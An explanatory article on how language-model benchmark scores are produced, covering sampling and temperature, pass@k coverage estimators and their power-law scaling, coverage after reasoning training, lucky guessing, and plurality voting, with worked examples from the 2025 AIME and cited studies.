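# Repeated Sampling and Benchmark Scores: How Language Model Accuracy Grows with Samples, and When Evaluation Results Mislead

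## How a reasoning benchmark produces a score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a method for marking the answers. (A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives.) Reasoning benchmarks contain problems that take several steps to solve, mostly in mathematics, science and programming. The score is usually the percentage of questions the model got right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and independent groups run the same questions to compare models from different companies.

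A model that answers the same questions twice will often get two different percentage scores. Whoever runs the test also makes choices that can change the score, such as how to word the question, how long an answer may be, and what counts as a match.

Benchmark scores affect decisions about releasing models and funding research. OpenAI writes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a post about broken tasks in a popular coding benchmark, that such results inform its deployment and safety decisions, and that flawed evaluations can give "a false understanding of capabilities, misrepresenting safety cases". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Developers making that argument may overlook a dangerous skill if a score is too low, or rely on an ability the model lacks if it is too high. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be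 a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how poor results on a speech benchmark in 1987 helped to cut off funding for AI, and how an image benchmark, ImageNet, set off the deep learning boom in 2012.

### One item and its answer key

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for US high-school students, and for years it was also a standard test for language models. It is easy to mark by machine because the rules, reproduced in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems*, require every answer to be an integer from 000 to 999 and allow no partial credit.

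The first problem of the 2025 AIME I is to find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. Because b is above 9, b + 7 must also be above 16, which leaves only 28 and 56. So b is 21 or 49, and the sum is 70. Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1* gives the same answer, written as 070 in the contest's three-digit format.

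An *item* in the benchmark is a question plus whatever is needed to mark the answer, here the number 70. The reference answers to all the items form the *answer key*, which the model should never see.

In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested several dozen models on the 30 questions from that year's two AIME exams. Their procedure is a good example to follow step by step.

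### From prompt to sample

The model receives a *prompt*, the text that it has to continue. For the AIME, Balunovic and colleagues wrote "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within `\boxed{}`", added that the answer is an integer between 0 and 999, and pasted in the problem. In the typesetting language LaTeX, the boxed command draws a frame. Here it only marks the final answer so that the software can find it later.

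The model writes its response in *tokens*, the units into which it divides text. A token can be a single character, a piece of a word or a whole word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb of four English characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. Anthropic estimates about 3.5 characters per token for its Claude models.

At each step the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier next token. The software turns the logits into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This goes on until the model produces a token that marks the end or the response hits a length limit. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, set out the arithmetic. If ℓᵢ is the logit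 of token i, then

probability of token i = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the *temperature*, a setting that the evaluator picks. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the favourite rises to about 87%, and at 2 it falls to about 51%. As the temperature approaches zero, the favourite wins every time, which goes by the name of greedy decoding. Many set-ups also throw out the unlikely end of the vocabulary before they draw, for instance by keeping only the k likeliest tokens.

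One complete response, drawn this way for one item, is a *sample* (or an attempt). Reasoning models produce long samples because they write out their working before they answer. On the contests that Balunovic and colleagues ran, GPT-5 at its high-effort setting averaged 15,390 tokens per problem, or about 11,500 words by OpenAI's rule of thumb. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b averaged 44,214 tokens.

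That length is a large part of why the same model can give different answers to the same question. If the most likely token had a probability of 99.9% at every step, the chance of drawing it every time over 15,000 steps would still be only about three in ten million. Most departures are harmless, such as "thus" in place of "so", but some change the reasoning that follows. For example, a sample might list the divisors of 56 but drop the condition that b exceeds 9, then add 1, 7, 21 and 49 to get 78.

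Setting the temperature to zero, known as greedy decoding, removes the deliberate randomness, but Hariri and colleagues warn that it still may not reproduce the same output exactly. When two tokens are nearly tied, tiny differences in numerical precision or in how the hardware groups requests can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then builds on that token.

### From sample to verdict

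Before the software can compare an 11,500-word response with the correct answer, 70, it has to find the response's final answer, a step called *answer extraction*. In the AIME set-up, it looks for the box and takes the answer from it. If a response reaches 70 but never boxes it, or the length limit cuts the response off halfway through, the software has nothing to compare.

The next step is to compare the model's answer with the answer key. "070" and "70" are different strings but equal as integers. Harder contests have answers with fractions and square roots, where the same number can be written in different ways, such as 1/√2 and √2/2. Balunovic and colleagues therefore wrote a parser that converts the boxed answer into an algebraic expression and tests whether it is equivalent to the one in the key. They also had a language model judge each answer separately, and they manually checked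 every case where the parser and the judge disagreed.

The *grader* is the procedure that marks each answer right or wrong. For a multiple-choice question it can be a few lines of code that compare letters, and for a programming task it is usually a suite of tests that the code has to pass. It can also be a person or another language model. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, code is fast, cheap and repeatable but can reject a valid answer written in an unexpected form; a model can handle free-form text, but its verdicts vary; and human experts are the gold standard but are slow and expensive. A grader produces a *false positive* when it accepts a wrong answer and a *false negative* when it rejects a correct one.

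*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of MathArena, which has retired the contests because models had become too good at them and now takes its questions from recent research papers. The harder questions also made the parser brittle. Since August 2026, a language model has compared each final answer with the reference instead. When the team tested this judge on all its earlier research questions with final answers, it agreed with the established verdict on 99.65% of responses. In the same month, the team gave the models tools for computation, including Python and the algebra software SageMath, but no internet access. The models that took the AIME had no tools.

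Unlike the grader, a *verifier* is part of the system under test, which uses it to accept, reject or rank its own samples before answering. It has to work without the answer key. For the bases problem, a verifier could be a short program that takes the bases a sample has found and does the division. In base 21 the numerals 17 and 97 stand for 28 and 196, and 196 is 7 × 28. In base 49 they stand for 56 and 448, and 448 is 8 × 56. Both bases pass, and the program can check them without the correct answer, 70. Verifiers can also produce false positives. This program would pass a sample that found only base 49 and answered 49, because it checks the bases on the list but not whether any are missing.

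A "verifier" that can read the answer key is really a grader, and outside a benchmark there is no answer key. Hariri and colleagues tested a checking model that reads the reference answer, and they treat its choices among samples purely as a diagnostic.

### From verdicts to a score

One sample may end in 70 and the next in 78, so the model's ability to solve the bases problem is better described by a *success rate* than by a yes or no. The success rate is the probability that a fresh sample is correct. It varies by item; Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. Rates strictly between zero and one are common. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 samples from gpt-oss, at high effort, for each of 3,600 graduate-level questions. The model got 650 questions wrong every time, 341 right every time, and the other 2,609 right in some samples and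 wrong in others.

*Single-sample accuracy*, usually written pass@1, is the average of the success rates. For n items with success rates p₁ to pₙ,

single-sample accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

If a model's success rates on three items are 100%, 60% and 20%, its average success rate is 60%. That is also the share of items the model will answer correctly, on average, with one try at each.

Evaluators can't observe the success rates directly, so they estimate them by drawing samples and counting the correct answers. Balunovic and colleagues drew four samples per question. For thirty AIME questions, that makes 120 graded answers, and GPT-5's reported 95.0% means that 114 of them were correct. Drawing more samples makes the estimate for each question more precise but doesn't change the quantity being estimated.

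An average hides the spread beneath it. A model that succeeds half the time on every item has a single-sample accuracy of 50%, and so does a model that always solves one half of the items and never the other. With ten tries at each item the first model would almost certainly get every item right at least once, whereas the second would still be at half. (The share of items that at least one of several samples gets right is called coverage.)

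The average also describes only the questions in the benchmark. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on those questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they must account for the chance selection of questions for the benchmark.

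### What the score belongs to

A model's benchmark score depends on the prompt, temperature, length limit and grader as well as the model. Training fixes only the model's *weights*, the numbers inside it that turn a text into logits. Whoever runs the test chooses everything else. Hariri and colleagues argue that the meaningful unit of comparison is the complete system: the weights, the prompt, the sampling settings, any rule for selecting one answer from several, any verifier, and the computing budget.

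The other parts vary a lot in how much they matter. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looks at four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond. This benchmark has 198 multiple-choice science questions. The implementations word the prompt differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 198 questions. So the wording may hardly matter for a recent reasoning model on a simple benchmark.

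On programming tasks, however, the model works through a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools and returns the results. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. But Dekoninck and colleagues, who now run each model inside its developer's own coding agent, found that the choice of agent had little effect on overall results in research mathematics. Both findings are probably right for their own tasks, since repairing software requires finding and editing files through the scaffold, while a mathematics question leaves most of the work to the model.

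Some influences on a score are accidental. Epoch AI found that one hosting company's service never received the reasoning-effort setting, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same.

A selection rule can affect the score more than any of this. For the contest questions, Balunovic and colleagues scored every sample. For the proofs of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, they had each model write 32 attempts per problem and pick the best one itself through a knockout tournament. GPT-5 scored highest, with 38% of the points. After looking through some of the unselected attempts, one of the human judges made a rough guess that the models, with the same weights, would have scored below 10% without the selection.

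### Where error enters

Almost every step in using the bases problem to evaluate a model can go wrong. An evaluator might draw a hundred samples, credit the item because one answer is 70, and print the result next to a rival's single-sample accuracy. A system that has to submit one answer may have the right one among its samples and pick 78. If it relies on a verifier with gaps, like the program that only does the division, each further sample is another chance for a wrong answer to be accepted. The grader may reject 070 for its leading zero. The key may be wrong, or the question may have two defensible readings. The benchmark's design can inflate a model's score by offering options that it can guess between or by using questions that were already in its training data. Some responses contain no answer because the model declined or the connection failed, and the score depends on whether the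 evaluator counts them as wrong or leaves them out. With only 30 questions, two equally good models can get different scores by chance. A second team that doesn't know the temperature or the length limit may get a different number and be unable to tell why. Finally, a reader may take a sound percentage on 30 contest problems as a measure of general mathematical ability.

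## How the chance of a correct answer grows with the number of samples

A model with a 30% success rate on an item will usually fail if it gets one try, but in five tries it will usually succeed at least once. If p is the success rate and the samples are independent, the chance that all k of them are wrong is (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one correct answer in k samples = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent sample has a probability p = 0.3 of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 83% with five samples and 97% with ten. Coverage, usually written pass@k, is the average of this chance over all the items in a benchmark, where k is the number of samples per item. At k = 1, it equals single-sample accuracy.

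In formal mathematics, a proof checker can find the correct answer among the samples, so higher coverage means more solved problems. If a system must pick one of its samples without a reliable checker, for instance by a vote, coverage is only an upper limit on its score.

### Estimating coverage from a limited set of samples

The simplest way to measure coverage at k = 5 is to draw five samples per item and check whether any is correct. The result is noisy because each item gives only a yes or no. Most evaluators now use the method set out in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex. They draw more than k samples per item, count the correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one correct answer.

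Suppose a model produces ten samples for an item and three are correct. There are 252 ways to choose five samples out of ten. A group of five has no correct answer only if all five come from the seven wrong samples, and there are 21 such groups. So the estimated coverage is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. In general, with n samples of which c are correct,

estimated coverage at k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

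where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The method needs n to be at least k.

This estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. Each of the 252 groups consists of five independent samples, so its chance of containing a correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)^5. The groups overlap heavily, but overlap doesn't change the expected value of an average.

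If five samples are drawn from the pool of ten without putting any back, the chance that all five are wrong is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6, which is the 21/252 from before. A shortcut is to put the observed rate, 3/10, straight into the formula for one item, which gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.832, as the chance of at least one correct sample. This is equivalent to putting each sample back before the next draw, so one wrong sample can count several times.

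The evaluator doesn't know a model's true success rate and has to estimate it from the samples. A model with a true rate of 30% will get one correct answer in some runs of ten and five in others. Averaged over all possible runs, the shortcut gives 0.760, while the unbiased estimator gives 0.832, the correct value for that rate. Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut still underestimates when n is more than five times k. It also gives a model a higher score on average when the evaluator draws more samples, even if k stays the same.

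Chen and colleagues hand-wrote the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark and drew 200 samples per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. The best temperature depended on the number of samples, k. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for 100, because a higher temperature makes the samples more varied and only one of them has to be right. Coverage figures measured at different temperatures are therefore hard to compare.

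### From one item to a benchmark

Success rates usually vary widely across a benchmark's items. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Three items with rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01 illustrate how this variation affects coverage.

| Samples | Item at 0.9 | Item at 0.3 | Item at 0.01 | Coverage (average of the three) | Formula applied to the average rate |
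|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Coverage at ten samples is 69%, well below the 99% we would predict by treating the single-sample accuracy of 40% as the success rate of every item. By then the model has almost certainly solved the two easier items, so nearly all further improvement must come from the item it solves once in a hundred tries.

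Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that for k above 1, the formula applied to the average rate overstates coverage whenever the rates differ. The overstatement grows as the rates spread out, so single-sample accuracy alone can't predict coverage.

### Brown and colleagues' 10,000 samples

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made these curves famous, using models that are now long out of date. It drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on mathematics and programming benchmarks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solved 82.9% of 128 competition problems at least once with 100 samples per problem, and 98.44%, or all but two, with 10,000. Pythia-160M, a tiny model even then, went from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000.

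Results on programming varied more between models. The share of competitive programming problems that Google's Gemma-2B solved rose from 0.02% to 7.1%, while every Pythia model still solved none after 10,000 samples. The researchers suspected that Pythia had seen too little code in training. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repair tasks, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

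Several attempts with a weak model could also be cheaper than one attempt with a strong one. With the same scaffold, five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model solved 29.62% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while a single attempt per task with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. The comparison relies on tests that pick out the working repair.

Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the number of samples, k. For most of the curves, the negative logarithm of coverage fell roughly as a power of k. This quantity is close to the share of items still unsolved when that share is small. The fit was loose in places, most clearly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a benchmark of formal proofs.

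### Where the power law comes from

A power law is odd here, because the chance of missing a single item falls exponentially. Each extra sample multiplies it by 1 − p, where p is the chance that one sample is correct. Llama's miss rate on the 128 competition problems was 17.1% at 100 samples and still 1.56% at 10,000. If all the problems had had the same success rate, the miss rate would have dropped to practically zero by 1,000 samples.

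Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the power law to the hardest items. After k samples, a model has almost certainly solved the items with success rates well above 1/k and missed those with rates well below it, so the miss rate is roughly the share of items with success rates under 1/k. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 lowers this threshold from 1% to 0.1%, and the model gains only the items in between. If there are always some items below the threshold, the average miss rate keeps falling slowly, even though the chance of missing each item falls exponentially.

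The *Beta distribution* makes this exact. It is a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two shape parameters, α and β. The density of items at success rate p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), so a small α means many items with rates near zero. To get the average miss rate, multiply the density by each item's miss rate, (1 − p)^k, and integrate:

average miss rate = (1 / B(α, β)) × ∫₀¹ p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β+k−1) dp = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

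Here B(α, β), the beta function, is the constant that makes the total probability equal one. Written with the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole, the result is

average miss rate = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k)]

and for large k the second bracket approaches k^(−α). That is the power law. The parameter β affects only the constant in front, because the shape of the distribution among easy items stops mattering once the model has solved them.

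With α = β = 1, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the miss rate is exactly 1/(k + 1). Single-sample accuracy is 50%, and ten samples leave 9% of items unsolved. If every item instead had a success rate of 50%, single-sample accuracy would be the same, but ten samples would leave only 0.1% unsolved.

The exponent also determines how many more samples it takes to lower the miss rate. Bay and Yearick point out that halving a miss rate that falls as k^(−α) takes 2^(1/α) times as many samples, so for α = 0.5 each halving takes four times as many. Llama's results on the competition problems fit this value fairly well. A hundred times as many samples cut the miss rate by a factor of 11, and k^(−0.5) predicts a factor of 10.

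The power law does not depend on the success rates following a Beta distribution. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation for any distribution whose density behaves like p^(α−1) near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions coverage follows a power law only if the success rates have this kind of tail.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on Brown's data for the Pythia models and on data on *jailbreaking*, in which an attacker tries many variants of a harmful request until the model complies. In both datasets, the miss rate on individual items fell exponentially. The average miss rate followed a power law for the Pythia models and for every jailbreaking target except Llama 3 8B. Attacks on that model succeeded for all 159 requests within the sampling budget, so it had no tail of very hard items,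 and its average miss rate fell faster than any power law.

If a model's success rate on some items is exactly zero, coverage levels off below 100% however many samples the evaluator draws. Sometimes the benchmark is at fault. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, an error in the answer key kept the larger Llama model from reaching 100% on a set of grade-school problems.

The power law affects how best to divide a fixed budget among many problems. According to Meir and colleagues, α is usually below 1, which makes it inefficient to retry each problem until the model solves it, because the hardest problems use up most of the attempts. With α = 0.5, four times the budget solves only about twice as many problems. The researchers prove that it is better to cycle through the unsolved problems, trying each once per round and dropping those the model solves. The number solved then grows in proportion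 to the budget, as long as the pool of problems is large.

### Coverage in recent models

More recent models have much higher single-sample accuracy but still gain a lot from extra samples. Hariri and colleagues ran 20 model configurations on 120 problems from four mathematics competitions of 2024 and 2025, with 80 samples per problem. Median coverage rose from 56.5% with one sample to 82.1% with 80, so 80 times as many samples cut the median miss rate by only a factor of about 2.4. The median share of problems that a configuration got right in all 80 samples was only 15%.

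Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, the strongest configuration on a single sample, went from 75.6% to 91.7%. On another set of 186 competition problems, Hariri and colleagues ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort. At 80 samples, its coverage was 72.6% at low effort, 91.9% at medium and 93.5% at high. Within 80 samples, repeated attempts at low effort didn't make up for the shorter reasoning.

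### Predicting coverage from fewer samples

Evaluators sometimes need to know how a model would behave over 10,000 samples per item, but most don't have the budget to draw that many. A company with hundreds of millions of users, for instance, will want to know about a harmful response that appears once in 10,000 tries. The unbiased estimator doesn't cover this case, because it only works when k is no larger than n, the number of samples drawn.

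The common approach is to measure coverage at small k, plot it on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why this often fails. The points all come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are noisier than others. Ordinary regression treats them as independent and equally reliable. The power law may also hold only at values of k beyond the measured range. In the paper's tests, the extended lines often predicted coverage above 100%.

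Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution to the raw counts of correct answers, choosing the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. They then calculate coverage at any k from the fitted distribution. They also allocate samples differently, giving each new one to the item with the fewest correct answers so far and breaking ties in favor of the item with the fewest attempts. Easy items soon stop receiving samples, so most of the budget goes to the hard ones.

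This helps because coverage at large k depends almost entirely on the hard items. Suppose a model gets an item wrong 80 times in a row. Its success rate could easily be 1%, in which case it will almost certainly solve the item in 10,000 samples. The rate could also be 0.01%, which gives it a 63% chance, or zero, in which case it never will. Distinguishing easy items from very easy ones doesn't help estimate coverage at large k.

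The researchers tested the method on mathematics, programming and jailbreaking data with 10,000 samples per item. They forecast coverage using a total of 10,000 samples, an average of under 100 per item. Their forecasts were the most accurate across the models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. An earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues consistently underestimated coverage at large k.

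Such a forecast still depends on the shape of the fitted curve. In a made-up example, Kazdan and colleagues gave half the items a success rate of 30% and the other half zero. When they spread the samples evenly, the forecast was too high, because hard items and impossible ones can both produce a short run of failures. Concentrating the samples on the unsolved items lowered the forecast towards the right value.

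### Coverage after training for reasoning

Some researchers use coverage at large k to study what a model is capable of. They take a single sample to show only what the model usually does, so they draw several hundred.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this idea to the training behind most reasoning models. In this training, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the kinds of response that led to correct answers are made more likely. The researchers compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They mainly used versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

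With one sample, the trained models were clearly better. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the *base models*, the versions from before the training, overtook them. On Minerva, a science and mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In a separate training run, single-sample accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but coverage at 256 samples fell.

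The curves can cross because training can raise the success rate on some items and lower it on others. Suppose a benchmark has two items, and the base model's success rates on them are 30% and 2%. After training, they are 90% and zero. Single-sample accuracy rises from 16% to 45%, but with 100 samples the base model's coverage is 93%, while the trained model's stays at 50%. Yue and colleagues saw much the same pattern on Minerva, where training left more items with success rates near 100%, fewer at 10% or 20%, and more at exactly zero.

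They concluded that this kind of training makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach, but doesn't teach it new ones. The base models also already gave high probability to the trained models' solutions. *Distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written-out reasoning, raised coverage at every k they tested.

The trained models' coverage might be lower because their output had become less varied. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so the loss of variety explains only part of the gap.

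Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, found the same loss after ordinary training on worked solutions, without reinforcement learning. They attribute the loss to "forks in the road", points in the solutions where several next steps look equally good and nothing in the text explains why one was chosen.

Their cleanest experiment is a path-finding puzzle in which nothing at the first branch shows which way leads to the target. Two small models learned from solutions that ran from the start to the target. During training, single-sample accuracy rose steadily, but coverage at large k rose and then fell, and the models became very confident in wrong branches as well as right ones. When the models learned from the same solutions written backwards, from the target to the start, they had no choice to make and coverage stayed near 100%.

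Nguyen and colleagues then tried grade-school mathematics, with half the training solutions in prose and half in code. Coverage at large k eventually dropped sharply when each problem appeared with only one kind of solution, but only slightly when each appeared with both. They also recovered part of the lost coverage without retraining, by forcing more variety in the first tokens of the response. This is evidence against a permanent loss of ability, because the model could still produce some of the missing solutions.

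It is unclear how far Yue and colleagues' conclusion generalises. They tested fairly small open models and the training methods of early 2025, and they suggested that longer training or better exploration might change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states the opposite conclusion in its title. For a user who gets one answer and has no checker, the trained model in the two-item example is much better, regardless of how the two models compare at 100 samples.

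### Lucky guesses

A more basic problem with using coverage to measure ability is that random guessing can produce high coverage. A program that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time, but its coverage at ten samples is 94%, because 1 − 0.75^10 = 0.944. A model that always answers 90% of the questions correctly, and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others, has 90% coverage at every k. The random guesser overtakes it at the ninth sample. Their curves cross just as the base and trained models' curves do, even though the guesser has no ability to answer the questions.

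Questions without answer options are harder to guess, but repeated guessing can still succeed. The AIME contests allow 1,000 possible answers. Blind guessing would find the right answer to 12% of the items with 128 samples and 64% with 1,024, both of which Yue and colleagues mention as realistic sample sizes. Language models don't guess uniformly, and a flawed argument may be more or less likely than a blind guess to land on the right integer.

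To check whether lucky guesses explained the result, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest items, those with success rates above zero but below 5%. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such items, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had one for five of six, leaving out an unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The curves also crossed on programming tasks, where a guess has little chance of passing a full set of tests, though weak tests can let wrong programs through. Lucky guessing therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result, but the AIME check covers too few items to show how much of the gap there is due to guessing.

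The danger is greatest with multiple-choice benchmarks. The 3,600 graduate-level questions that Hariri and colleagues gave to gpt-oss come from SuperGPQA, which has up to ten options per question. At high effort, the model had a single-sample accuracy of 45% and a coverage of 82%. Random guessing among ten options would give a single-sample accuracy of 10%, but a coverage of over 99.9% at 80 samples. The model's coverage was lower because it got some questions wrong every time. Its single-sample accuracy is good evidence that it knows a lot of the material, but its coverage could include any number of questions that it got right once by luck.

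## Choosing one answer from many samples

A user who asks a model a question receives one answer. If the system draws 80 samples and only one is correct, the user benefits only if the system returns that one. Most questions have no checker that could identify it, so the system needs a rule for choosing, and a poor rule can lose most of the benefit of the extra samples. The two common rules are to return the most frequent answer and to return the answer that a scoring model rates highest.

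### The plurality vote

In a *plurality vote*, also known as self-consistency, the system draws N samples and extracts the final answer from each. It ignores samples without an answer and groups equivalent answers, so that 070 and 70 count together. It then returns the answer with the most votes, using a fixed rule to break ties.

Suppose ten samples for the bases problem end in 70 four times, in 78 three times, and in 21, 28 and 49 once each. The vote returns 70, which is correct, even though six of the samples are wrong. Hariri and colleagues avoid the more familiar name "majority voting" because the winner doesn't need more than half the votes.

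As N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, by the law of large numbers. Suppose the model's most probable answer has probability a and the second most probable has a lower probability b. With enough samples, every answer's share of the votes is almost certain to differ from its probability by less than (a − b)/2, and the most probable answer then wins the vote.

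So as the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy on any one item approaches 100% if the model's most common answer is correct and 0% if it is wrong. Averaged over a benchmark, it approaches the share of items whose most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the "modal ceiling", after the mode, or most common value. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives much the same proof. The word "ceiling" is slightly too strong, because with few samples a correct runner-up sometimes wins by luck, which can put the vote's accuracy above the limit until more samples remove the effect.

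*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls the vote a "mode amplifier" because the chance that it picks anything other than the model's most likely answer shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, and equally fast whether that answer is right or wrong.

### Two items with the same success rate

On one item, a model might give the correct answer with probability 0.3, one particular wrong answer with probability 0.4, and each of thirty other wrong answers with probability 0.01. On a second item, it might also give the correct answer with probability 0.3, but give each of seventy wrong answers with probability 0.01.

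| Samples | Coverage, either item | Vote's accuracy, one wrong answer at 0.4 | Vote's accuracy, wrong answers scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% | 81% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 11% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

On the first item, the vote's accuracy rises slightly at first, to about 37% with six or seven samples, because the rare answers become less likely to win. After that, the main competitors are the correct answer, with probability 0.3, and the wrong answer, with probability 0.4, so more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win. Someone who tested the vote with five samples would conclude that it helps on this item, but with 100 samples they would conclude that it hurts.

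On the second item, the model is wrong 70% of the time, but a vote over 100 samples almost always picks the correct answer. This is because the correct answer only needs more votes than the most common wrong answer, not more than all the wrong answers combined.

The two items have the same single-sample accuracy and the same coverage at every number of samples. A log that records only whether each sample was right or wrong doesn't show the difference between them, so predicting the result of a vote requires the answers themselves.

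### How far the vote falls short of coverage

Bay and Yearick measured the gap on public logs. One log contained 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model from Meta, for each of 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. Single-sample accuracy was about 27% and coverage reached 88%, but the vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. The model was right in more than half of its samples on only 20% of the problems. So more than half of the problems the vote got right were like the second item above, where the model was usually wrong but its wrong answers rarely matched.

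The results for GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, come from the logs of Brown and colleagues' experiment, which drew 10,000 samples per problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a single-sample accuracy of 77% and coverage of 100%, but its accuracy from voting stopped rising at 87%. With the 70-billion-parameter version, voting reached 97%.

These are weak models, but the gap persists in better ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507's coverage on 120 competition problems rose from 75.6% with one sample to 91.7% with 80. But Hariri and colleagues found that a vote over the 80 samples was right only 78.3% of the time, less than three percentage points above the accuracy of a single sample.

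A better selection rule could have corrected only some of the majority vote's errors. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) compares votes over 16 samples on 150 questions for three models. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 samples was correct 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the samples contained the correct answer in 43% of cases, so no rule for choosing among them could have fixed the other 57%.

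In programming, the vote can come much closer to coverage. *Semantic Voting* (2026) groups candidate programs by what they do when they run, rather than by their text, and returns one from the largest group. Across 18 configurations, it returned an incorrect program despite having a correct one among the samples on only 1.5% to 2.7% of problems on average. Almost all the failures happened because no sample was correct, so a better way of choosing would hardly help for those models and tasks.

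### When the average rises and most items get worse

Voting can slightly raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from two small models on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Voting raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

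Both can be true because the gains were larger than the losses. When the correct answer is the most common one but appears in only a third of samples, voting can raise accuracy on that question by more than 60 points. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 points on a question the model gets right 10% of the time, usually giving the same wrong answer otherwise. The questions also have only four options each, so the wrong answers can't spread out much.

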